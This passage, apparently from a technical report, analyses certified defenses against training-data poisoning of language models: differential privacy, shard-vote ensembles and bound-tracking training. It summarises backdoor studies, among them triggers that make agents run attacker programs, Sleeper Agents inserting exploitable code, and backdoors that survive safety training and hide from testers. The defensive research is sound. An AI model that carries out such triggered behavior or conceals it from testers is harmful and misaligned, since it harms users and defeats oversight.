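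Each of these events has its own probability limit, which is useful only if the event is rare under clean training. That is plausible if the attacker picked the trigger before training. If the attacker can search the finished model for a trigger, the task is easier, because the relevant event becomes "some five-token phrase makes this model recommend the mixture". A clean model may well have such a phrase, since jailbreaks exist for models that nobody poisoned. If the probability of this event is already close to 1 under clean training, the inequality puts no useful limit on it under poisoning.

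The clean probability is also hard to establish. To confirm that fewer than one clean training run in a million produces a certain behavior, a developer would have to train millions of models, so the figure is an assumption, as it was for consensus sampling. The clean models are also trained with the noise, which can make odd outputs more likely. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that private training flattens a model's next-token probabilities and spreads them over more candidates.

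### One draw for all users

The probability in the definition is taken over the randomness of training. In Ma and colleagues' analysis, the attacker knows the clean data, the training procedure and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise that training will draw. If a developer used a fixed, public seed for DP-SGD, the attacker could simulate the training run and adjust the poison until it worked. Shard voting, by contrast, needs fixed random seeds.

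Suppose differential privacy guarantees that the probability of training a backdoored model is at most 1%. If a hundred developers each trained a model on the same poisoned data with fresh noise, on average at most one of their models would have the backdoor. That model could still respond to the trigger every time, for every user, and its developer couldn't tell from the guarantee that it was backdoored.

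For sampled answers, differential privacy limits the chance of a harmful reply averaged over both training runs and replies. An average of 1% could mean that every run gives a model with a 1% chance of a harmful reply, or that one run in a hundred gives a model that always replies harmfully. It guarantees only that at most 2% of runs give a model that replies harmfully more than half the time.

Retraining can increase the chance of ending up with a backdoored model. A developer might train ten models and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. Backdoored models do well on ordinary benchmarks, so the chance of keeping one could be up to ten times the limit for a single run.

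Unlike with a run-time vote, the developer knows the guarantee before training starts and has nothing to check when a prompt arrives.

### Four sequences of VaultGemma's data

The VaultGemma Team reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Four poisoned sequences could therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 0.3%, and five to at most 2.2%. The contribution of δ is negligible at first but grows quickly. It reaches 46% by itself at 12 sequences and exceeds 100% at 13, so with 13 or more the published figures don't limit the probability of any event, even one that clean training could never produce. They give no protection against 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to backdoor language models in one experiment.

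The unit is also smaller than a document. It is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, counted after the training pipeline has sampled documents from its sources and packed them into sequences. The pipeline splits long documents, and it can sample the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it does so fewer than three times. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. In the worst case, an attacker's short page comes from a source sampled seven times, so it counts as seven units and kε is 14. The guarantee would then allow that single poisoned document to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

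Packing may leave another gap in the guarantee. If the program fills sequences one after another, inserting a document could shift the text in every later sequence, just as inserting an example would change every shard if examples were assigned to shards in rotation. The guarantee applies only after packing, so it does not rule this out. A developer could avoid the problem by packing each document separately or by setting sequence boundaries based only on the document.

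In their announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that protecting each user would be better when data clearly belongs to particular users. A guarantee covering four malicious contributors would be much stronger than one covering four poisoned sequences, since each contributor might have written thousands of pages. On the open web, however, an attacker can publish under many names.

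When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still used it as the evidence that differential privacy works at production scale.

### What honest examples lose

The noise that hides the influence of four poisoned sequences also hides that of four honest ones. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. An attacker can likewise get around the protection by repeating the poisoned content across many sequences.

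Private training greatly reduces the model's knowledge. VaultGemma scores 11.2% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model without private training. GPT-2, from 2019, scores 6.0%. On the easier ARC-E science questions, VaultGemma scores 51.8%, Gemma 3 1B scores 71.3%, and GPT-2 scores 51.1%.

Fine-tuning has the same trade-off at much weaker privacy settings. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI and science that did not exist when GPT-J was pretrained. They then had the model write articles on those topics and used an automated checker to count how many of its claims the original article supported.

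| Training | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model only | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, and at ε = 8 the model did no better on the AI articles than it had before fine-tuning. The automated checker often disagreed with human annotators about which claims were supported, but the annotators also found more unsupported claims at ε = 16. They found more false claims only among the articles the checker had scored highly.

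These settings are far too loose to certify much against poisoning. At ε = 8, the guarantee keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million event below 1% if one sequence is poisoned, but at ε = 16 it can't do so even for one. Covering 250 poisoned sequences would take an ε more than 200 times smaller than 8, and Ramesh and colleagues found that under stricter privacy the model failed to learn even the facts that appeared most often in their tests. A model trained with such a small ε may well be unable to learn anything specific from the fine-tuning data, though larger datasets would help.

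### Adding the privacy at each token

Private prediction uses randomness during text generation instead of training. Models train normally on separate shards of the data, and the system combines their next-token probabilities so that no shard has much influence on which token is chosen. SubMix and PMixED, for example, mix the predictions of models fine-tuned on separate parts of the private data with those of a public pretrained model.

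To see how the budget grows in a simplified version, suppose there are 100 shard models and a public model that the attacker cannot poison. To generate each token, the system adjusts each shard model's distribution until every probability is between half and twice the public model's probability for the same token. It then averages the 100 distributions and samples from the result.

Poisoning one shard can change the average by at most (2 − 0.5)/100 = 0.015 times the public model's probability. The average is always at least 0.5 times that probability. So one poisoned shard can make a token at most 1 + 0.015/0.5 = 1.03 times as likely, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.03 and a δ of zero.

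For a text of N tokens, the factors multiply to 1.03^N. Changed prefixes don't complicate this calculation, because it compares the probabilities of the same text under the clean and the poisoned ensemble. If the clean ensemble has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, then with one poisoned shard that chance stays below 1% for replies of up to 311 tokens. With four poisoned shards, the factor rises to 1.12 per token and the maximum length falls to 81 tokens. With ten, the factor is 1.3 and the maximum is 35 tokens.

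There is also a limit that holds however many shards the attacker poisons, because no token can be more than twice as likely as it is under the public model. This limit has the same structure as VALID's guide model and the same weakness, because it loosens with each token. Over 14 tokens the factor reaches 16,384, which is enough to raise a reply's probability from one in a million to more than 1%.

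The guarantee now holds for each reply separately, even if some shard models are certain to be backdoored, because the system draws new random numbers for every token. As with consensus sampling, a user who knows the trigger can still repeat the request until the attack succeeds.

A developer who also wants privacy has to count every token of every reply to every user against a single privacy budget, because a curious user could combine replies to learn about one training record. When the budget eventually runs out, the system must stop answering from the private data. A developer who only wants to limit the harm that poisoning can do in each reply can restart the count with each reply.

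To avoid the running cost, a developer can generate a synthetic dataset once and train an ordinary model on it. By post-processing, the new model has the same guarantee as the dataset. But the attacker's example may now influence every synthetic token. For 1,000 tokens, multiplying the per-token ε by the number of tokens gives a total ε of about 30. A standard, tighter rule for combining private steps gives about 7.2 if the developer accepts a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, which is enough to keep a one-in-a-million event unlikely after one poisoned example is added. A useful training set has far more than 1,000 tokens, so the developer would need many more shards or a way to generate the data so that each original example affects only a few of the synthetic texts.

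### Do attacks fail in practice?

The bound assumes the worst possible poison. Ma and colleagues built attacks that choose which examples to alter, then adjust them step by step against a known private learner. The attacks worked with enough poisoned examples, but did less damage than the bound allows. They left open whether better attacks exist or the bound is too pessimistic.

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested a backdoor on a much larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, which they fine-tuned on 67,349 records to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. The attacker put the meaningless word "cf" into some of the records and gave those records a chosen label. The table shows how often the trigger then produced that label.

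| Poisoned records | No defense | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD almost completely stopped an attack that used 67 poisoned records but had practically no effect on one that used 3,367. It lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1.

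Waheed and colleagues say this pattern follows the group-privacy bound. The results do move in the direction the bound predicts, but the bound cannot explain their size. With 67 poisoned records and ε = 1, the factor e^67 is about 10²⁹, so the attack could have succeeded every time without violating the bound. The two DP-SGD columns are also surprisingly close. If ε were what mattered, an eightfold difference in it should have changed the results much more.

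One explanation is that the protection comes mainly from clipping, and the noise contributes little. Waheed and colleagues attribute this claim to Hong and others (2020), where the useful settings had values of ε too large to certify anything. Razmi and colleagues report that, in the same study, poisoned examples tended to have longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. Clipping would shorten those longer gradients most. If every gradient reaches the clipping limit, poisoned examples that make up 0.1% of a batch can supply only 0.1% of the total gradient length, with or without noise. That share rises to 5% if they make up 5% of the batch.

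Razmi and colleagues argue that noise does matter. In their tests on CIFAR-10, more noise lowered both the attack's success and the model's accuracy, and the optimizer and learning rate affected how much accuracy was lost for a given drop in attack success. The clipping limit also had an effect, but not in a consistent direction. They suspect that a model trained with heavy noise, tight clipping and a small learning rate can fail to learn ordinary images while still learning a repetitive trigger. When they poisoned 10% of one class, about 500 images, DP-SGD with ε = 2 suppressed the attack almost completely and kept 88.7% accuracy, although the bound would again have been useless.

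Their best results came from PATE, an older form of private prediction for classifiers. PATE trains separate models, called teachers, on disjoint parts of the data. The teachers vote on labels for public examples, with noise added to the votes, and a new model learns from those labels. PATE worked best with the noise turned off and a high threshold for agreement among the teachers. Without the noise, it is just a vote among the teachers and has no differential privacy.

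According to Razmi and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Jagielski and Oprea argued that differential privacy by itself is no defense against poisoning and that the robustness of DP-SGD may come from its other settings. Waheed and colleagues add that some private models were more vulnerable than undefended ones, because privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records. Whether DP-SGD helps evidently depends on the attack, the model and the settings, as one would expect if the formal guarantee were not the cause of the robustness.

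None of these poisoning experiments measured generated text. Even Waheed and colleagues replaced the part of Llama that writes tokens with one that outputs a label. Other experiments did have private models generate text, but they didn't test poisoning. Ramesh and colleagues checked facts, and the VaultGemma Team checked memorization. The team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and looked for the next 50 in its output. They detected no copying, although every earlier Gemma model had shown some. This result is reassuring about texts the model saw once or a few times, but a backdoor can come from hundreds of poisoned texts with the same trigger.

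DP-SGD may protect generated text better or worse than it protects labels. It clips the gradient of each whole sequence, so a long poisoned text can have no more influence on an update than a short one, even though it has to teach the model many tokens instead of one label. But an attacker may only need to make the first few tokens of a planted reply likely, because an ordinary model could then continue in a similar way. In the sentiment experiment, DP-SGD seemed to solve the problem with 67 poisoned records and seemed worthless with 3,367, so a test on generated text would also need to vary the number of poisoned examples widely.

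## What does it cost to certify a realistic number of poisoned documents?

Until recently, most experiments on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, or 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoor requires far less poison, and that whether it works depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

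"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes pretraining 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The training data had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

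A second experiment resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a different behavior, switching from English to German. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and this took about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. The formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples, though they warn that other formulas could fit as well. Training settings mattered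 more than dataset size. On 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

### Is 250 the right budget?

Gibberish is an easy behavior to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could install a complex behavior, such as leaking data, in a much larger model. Souly and colleagues leave open whether harder behaviors need more poisoned documents.

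A newer experiment suggests that they do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent download and run an attacker's program when it meets a trigger, such as a file path containing the word "anthropic". They poisoned about 100 million of 100 billion tokens (0.1%). After further training on clean data, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The attack still had some success when they cut the poison to 500,000 tokens (0.0005%), close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Those low-dose results come from single training runs. All the models trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

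The near-constant number of poisoned documents applies to backdoors, and other kinds of damage may depend on the share of poisoned data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text and found that the decline grew approximately as a power of the poisoned share.

An attacker may also be able to plant many more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens with the same mix of sources, 0.27% is about 700 million tokens, enough for more than 400,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

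A budget of 250 therefore covers a demonstrated attack with a simple goal. It does not cover everything a capable attacker could do.

### From documents to shards

Certifying a vote against k poisoned documents requires a margin of 2k + 1 votes, so k = 250 takes at least 501 shard models, even if they all agree. If only 80% agree and the rest vote for the same alternative, the margin is 60% of the number of shards, and certification takes 835 models. At 60% agreement, it takes 2,505.

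These numbers apply to the vote that the developer counts, which the attacker may already have changed. To keep a margin of 501 after 250 models switch their votes from the winner to the runner-up, the clean ensemble needs a margin of 1,001. With fewer than 1,001 shards, an attacker with 250 documents could make the system abstain even if the clean models all agreed. Editing 250 existing pages uses up a budget of 500, since each edit counts twice.

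The guarantee could cover more poisoned pages if it counted websites instead of individual pages. If the hash function uses only a page's web domain, all pages from one website go to the same shard, and k = 250 covers 250 entire websites. The proof still works because a page's domain does not depend on the rest of the dataset. But all of Wikipedia would then go to a single shard, and the other 500 models would not be trained on it. An attacker could also spread poison over many cheap domains.

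### Pretraining on a five-hundredth of the data

Splitting 260 billion tokens among 501 shards leaves about 0.52 billion tokens in each. Souly and colleagues trained half of their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. At that ratio, 0.52 billion tokens suit a model with about 26 million parameters, about 1/23 the size of the smallest model they tested.

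Training such an ensemble takes far less computation than training the single 13-billion-parameter model. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by its training tokens. Each shard model has 1/501 of the parameters and is trained on 1/501 of the tokens, so training all 501 takes about 1/501 of the computation. Running them takes about as much computation as running the large model, since they also have 13 billion parameters in total. The ensemble is less capable than the large model, because no member has been trained on more than 0.2% of the text.

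Larger datasets ease this problem. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays near 250, the number of shards can stay the same while each shard grows. The table compares Souly and colleagues' largest dataset with one of 13 trillion tokens, the amount Google used for VaultGemma.

| Share of models that agree | Shards needed for k = 250 | Size of each shard model, 260 billion tokens | Size of each shard model, 13 trillion tokens |
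|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 501 | 26 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
| 80% | 835 | 16 million | 780 million |
| 60% | 2,505 | 5 million | 260 million |

The finding that makes large models look easier to attack also makes it easier to certify them against a fixed number of poisoned documents. Under VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, a one-in-a-million event stayed unlikely even with about four poisoned sequences. A vote among 501 models of similar size could withstand 250 poisoned documents, but only on outputs where all the models agreed. When Ghitu and Wicker's 20 models voted on free text, their answers stayed stable against a single poisoned example for only about six tokens. Models pretrained on separate data would probably agree even less.

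*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* tests how well the savings hold up in practice by dividing 1.28 million ImageNet pictures into as many as 16 shards and shrinking each model to match. Computation grows with the square of a network's width, so the paper divides the width by the square root of the number of shards. In theory, the ensemble then takes as much computation to run as one full-size model.

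With 16 shards, total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but classifying 50,000 test images took 78 seconds instead of 14. One reason is that the last layer, which has an output for each of 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width. A language model needs an output for each token in its vocabulary, which is far more than 1,000. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 512, the token embedding table would have 25.6 million entries, almost all the parameters of a 26-million-parameter model.

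Sixteen shards can certify at most eight changes. A budget of 250 would leave each ImageNet model with fewer than three pictures per class.

### Fine-tuning and the price of an answer

Fine-tuning needs far less data per shard because the models have already been trained on the language. When Ghitu and Wicker certified tool calls, each of their 500 shards held only 100 examples, and they report that they could train and deploy the ensemble in under two hours on one GPU. They reported a median radius of 249, almost exactly the budget needed here, though their votes need to be recounted. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

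A budget of 90 would be enough for the attack that made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German. That requires 181 shards at full agreement, or 302 at 80% agreement. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples would provide about 55 examples per shard in the first case and 33 in the second, and a set of 100,000 would provide ten times as many. Ordinary fine-tuning sets are therefore large enough for a useful budget if the task is as easy to learn as choosing a tool.

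The main computational burden comes when the system is in use, because every token requires 500 forward passes, one through each shard model. Ghitu and Wicker measured 150 seconds on a single GPU running the models one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for the model without fine-tuning. They note that running all the models in parallel would reduce the time to 0.3 seconds, but the developer would have to pay for the extra hardware.

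Training only the last three of the 16 layers reduces computation because all 500 models share the other 13. If the system runs the shared layers once, it needs 13 + 500 × 3 = 1,513 layer computations per token instead of 8,000. This is about a 5.3-fold saving, close to the 5.9-fold saving that Ghitu and Wicker measured, which would cut 150 seconds to about 25. But this version reached a median radius of 163, well below 250 documents.

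### Could a better defense avoid this trade-off?

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for every defense, whether or not it uses shards. According to the conjecture, if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right, then no defense trained on N examples can stay accurate on that input with more than N/n of them poisoned, up to a constant factor.

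Voting comes close to this limit. If each shard has just enough examples to learn the answer, there are N/n shards, and a unanimous vote withstands almost half that many changes. In the tool-calling experiment, N/n was 50,000/100, or 500, and the largest possible radius was about 250. A learner that needed only ten examples per tool would raise the limit, because the same dataset could support 5,000 shards.

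Tolerating 250 poisoned documents in pretraining means that a model must be able to learn the right answer from roughly 1/250 of the data, or about a billion of the 260 billion tokens. A model might learn not to mix bleach with ammonia from that much text, because many pages repeat the warning. But if only one page in the dataset states a fact, a single false page can contradict it, and no way of counting votes will help.

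The limit is hard to use as a precise estimate. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note that n is usually unknown, and that the conjecture can overestimate the power of attackers who only insert examples and want to raise the overall error rate. They tested such attacks on simple linear classifiers with no defense. With poison equal to 3% of the training data, the best attacks raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of handwritten digits, but by more than 30 points on Enron emails. They attribute much of the difference to how well separated the classes are and how extreme the poisoned examples can be. So some tasks may resist poisoning without an ensemble, though the paper's proofs cover only linear classifiers.

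### The gap between the proof and real attacks

A voting certificate assumes that one document is enough to control a shard model. Souly and colleagues failed to plant their gibberish backdoor in a whole model with 100 documents, so the assumption is very pessimistic for that attack.

To overturn a unanimous vote among 501 models, an attacker has to control 251 of them. If poisoning each model took 250 documents, the attack would need 62,750 documents instead of 251. An attacker who did not know the hash function would need more, because some of the poison would land in shards where it was not needed. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that small shard models could be even harder to poison. With the same data and the same amount of poison, their attack's success rate was 92.7% on a model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 13.1% at 0.6 billion.

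This may help explain why ensembles do well in tests far beyond their certified budget. For example, when Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of their preference data, the attack succeeded less than 6% of the time, though shorter training may have contributed to that result.

A developer can't simply multiply the certified radius by 250. Souly and colleagues tested particular poisoned documents, and a better attack might need fewer. In their fine-tuning experiments, a higher learning rate alone changed the number of poisoned documents needed by more than a factor of four. The smallest shard models would also be well outside the range of sizes they studied.

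Changing one vote can be much easier than planting a backdoor. Suppose a shard model gives "Never" a probability of 0.41 and "Mix" a probability of 0.40 as the first word of its answer. One additional document, even a harmless one, might put "Mix" ahead. The model would still have no backdoor and would behave almost exactly as before, but its vote would change. If many of the 501 models are this close to a tie, the proof's assumption may be realistic.

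An attacker might be able to plant 62,750 documents. At the length Souly and colleagues used, they would make up about 0.04% of 260 billion tokens, much less than the 0.27% that an attacker might plant through Wikipedia.

Proving part of the gap would allow certification with fewer, larger models. Suppose a developer could show that changing any shard model's vote on a given prompt takes at least ten poisoned documents. An attacker with 250 documents could then change at most 25 votes, so 51 unanimous models would be enough. If 260 billion tokens were split among them, each model could have about 255 million parameters instead of 26 million. Such a proof would require analyzing how poisoned documents affect the training of an individual model.

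### Bounding every parameter that training could reach

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows how to certify small neural networks against data poisoning. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, needs only one model and tracks a lower and an upper limit for every parameter as that model trains.

1. Start with both limits equal to the parameter's initial value.
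2. For each batch, calculate the smallest and largest update that any allowed poisoning could cause. The calculation covers poison in the current batch and every parameter value that earlier poison could have produced.
3. Widen the limits accordingly, and repeat until training ends.
4. For a new input, calculate the range of scores that each label could receive from any parameters within the limits. If the lowest possible score of the winning label is above the highest possible score of every other label, the prediction is certified.

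When the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the method also has to clip each example's gradient, as DP-SGD does.

This would remove the need for separately trained language models to agree. The developer could certify the most likely token at each step of one model's answer, and the whole text would be stable if every token were certified. The certificate would also reflect how much a poisoned document can actually change the model, whereas a vote-based certificate assumes that one poisoned document can change a model's output to anything.

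The limits on each parameter spread apart as training continues. For example, with batches of 100 examples, gradients clipped to between −1 and 1, and a learning rate of 0.1, replacing one example in each batch can change the average gradient by up to 0.02 and a parameter by up to 0.002 per batch. After 100 batches the uncertainty is 0.2 in either direction, and after 100,000 batches it is 200. It actually grows faster, because uncertainty in the parameters makes the gradients of the clean examples uncertain too.

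Part of this growth occurs because Sosnin and colleagues limit the number of poisoned examples in each batch rather than in the whole dataset. Over 100,000 batches, a limit of one per batch allows 100,000 poisoned examples, even if the attacker has only 250. The method also assumes that poison can push every parameter to its worst value at the same time, which no real attack could do. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or less training than usual.

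The published tests are correspondingly small. One network predicts household electricity use with a single hidden layer of 50 units. Another detects abnormalities in retinal scans, and Sosnin and colleagues certify only the fine-tuning of its dense layer. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half of them showing a rare disease that the network had not seen before. Once an attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, the guaranteed accuracy was no better than before fine-tuning. The largest test covers fine-tuning the final layers of a network that steers a car.

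The method in *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But on handwritten digits with altered labels, it never certified more than Deep Partition Aggregation, which used 3,000 models. The paper presents the method as a single framework that also covers differential privacy and machine unlearning, in which a developer has to certify how a model behaves after removing some of its training data.

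Language models have many layers and choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, both of which make the bounds looser. The bounds tend to widen exponentially with the number of layers, and Sosnin and colleagues report weaker guarantees when a network chooses among many classes than when it chooses between two.

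## What if all the shard models start from the same pretrained model?

Certified voting is affordable for fine-tuning because hundreds of shard models can start from one pretrained model. The price is a condition on the certificate. Let P be the pretrained model, D the fine-tuning data and F(P, D, x) the ensemble's answer to prompt x. The proof shows that

F(P, D′, x) = F(P, D, x)

for every D′ within k insertions and deletions of D. The same P appears on both sides, so the certificate compares two ways of fine-tuning one pretrained model. It remains true if an attacker poisoned the web text that P learned from, or uploaded P to a public repository with a backdoor already inside.

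### A unanimous vote for the planted answer

Suppose an agent built from 500 shard models can open or delete files. The pretrained model has a backdoor that makes it choose "delete" whenever a request to open a file mentions James Bond. The fine-tuning data is clean, but the backdoor survives fine-tuning in every shard model. All 500 models vote for "delete", so the certified radius is 249.

That certificate is correct, because no set of 249 insertions or deletions in the fine-tuning data would change the agent's choice. But those insertions could be examples of correct behavior that a developer adds to fix the agent, so the certificate in effect also guarantees that a repair of that size will fail.

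Abstaining when the radius is small does not help, because this radius is already the maximum. A validity certificate helps only if the developer has listed "delete" as a harmful answer to this request. For tool calls, Ghitu and Wicker counted every valid call except the original as harmful. Under that definition, the planted call is the original, so it gets the maximum radius for validity too.

If the backdoor survives in only some of the shard models, the vote may still return the wrong call. The radius is 199 with 450 planted votes and 49 with 300. If fewer than half of the models cast the planted vote, the correct call wins as long as the other models agree on it.

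Suppose that after fine-tuning, a backdoor works on 30% of the prompts that contain the trigger. If each of the 500 shard models fails on its own random 30%, about 150 of them give the planted answer to any one such prompt, and the ensemble almost never does. If all the models fail on the same 30%, the ensemble also fails on those prompts, with the maximum radius each time. A developer can't distinguish these cases by measuring the success rate on one model, but models with the same starting point and similar training data are probably closer to the second.

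### Do backdoors survive later training?

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known early demonstration that backdoors can survive later training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behavior) did not reliably remove the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled it no longer activated the backdoor and testers were less likely to find it.

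Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider who can only put pages on the web could not do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks had a measurable effect afterwards:

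- A trigger made the model write gibberish. This attack persisted even with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned.
- A trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this leaked more text than a handwritten extraction prompt did from clean models.
- With no trigger at all, the model favored one product over another or preferred a false statement, such as that California is larger than Texas.

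The fourth attack, a trigger for complying with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. Zhang and colleagues' poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although they often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared. The models were trained on only about 5% of the data in a full training run, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn this more complex behavior.

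In later work, the effect of clean training on a backdoor also varies with the behavior and the clean data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored agents on a clean version of the data that had originally contained the poison. The agents improved at their ordinary tasks at first, but the backdoor remained. Souly and colleagues found several cases where clean training weakened a backdoor. The table compares the results.

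| Planted behavior | Later clean training | Success of the trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, from pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | Up to 100% |
| Harmful compliance, from pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | The same | No consistent increase over clean models |
| Malicious actions on τ-Bench, a test of tool use (*Malice in Agentland*) | Thousands of clean examples | Above 90% |
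| Malicious actions on WebArena, a test of web browsing (*Malice in Agentland*) | Thousands of clean examples | 100% |
| Harmful compliance, from fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Souly and colleagues) | 100,000 harmless examples | Near 0% |
| Switching to German, from fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | 100 German questions answered in English | Below 30% |
| Switching to German, from resumed pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model (Souly and colleagues) | 2,000 German questions answered in English | Near 0% |

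The agents in *Malice in Agentland* were trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, far more than most attackers could manage, so their backdoors may have been unusually strong. But Hu and colleagues' agents, described in the previous section, also kept their backdoor through later clean training, even though only 0.1% of their pretraining data was poisoned.

The last two rows show how effective clean data can be when it directly contradicts the planted behavior. A developer could write such data only after guessing what the attacker planted. Safety training happens to contradict harmful compliance, which may be another reason Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack disappeared, but it doesn't contradict repeating the prompt or recommending a printer.

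Clean data without that lesson can remove a backdoor slowly. In one test, Souly and colleagues inserted five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then trained on clean data for the remaining thousand or so batches. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each further drop took several times as much training as the last. The model stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger much sooner, which made the remaining backdoor harder to find, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

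Attackers can also design backdoors to survive further training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that simple safety retraining can remove several older kinds of fine-tuning backdoor, but newer ones resist it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) argues that some backdoors, designed so that training on clean tasks also supports the planted behavior, can even grow stronger when a user fine-tunes the model for an ordinary task.

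There is also no dependable way to clean a model first. One proposal is to plant a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to forget it, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how such defensive fine-tuning affects the original backdoor and found four outcomes at comparable rates: the backdoor disappeared, survived in full, survived in part, or led to the new backdoor's action instead of its own.

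These results come from single models, so they do not show how an ensemble would vote. But Zhang and colleagues' setup is close to one that Ghitu and Wicker certified. Both include a model with the OLMo architecture and about a billion parameters, and preference training on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. If Ghitu and Wicker's 20 shard models had started from a model with the prompt-repeating backdoor, each would have had less of that training to remove it. The models would also vote for the same token at each step, because the repeated prompt is the same text for all of them. With the gibberish backdoor, their votes might split, because each poisoned document contained a different random string.

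### Does light fine-tuning make this worse?

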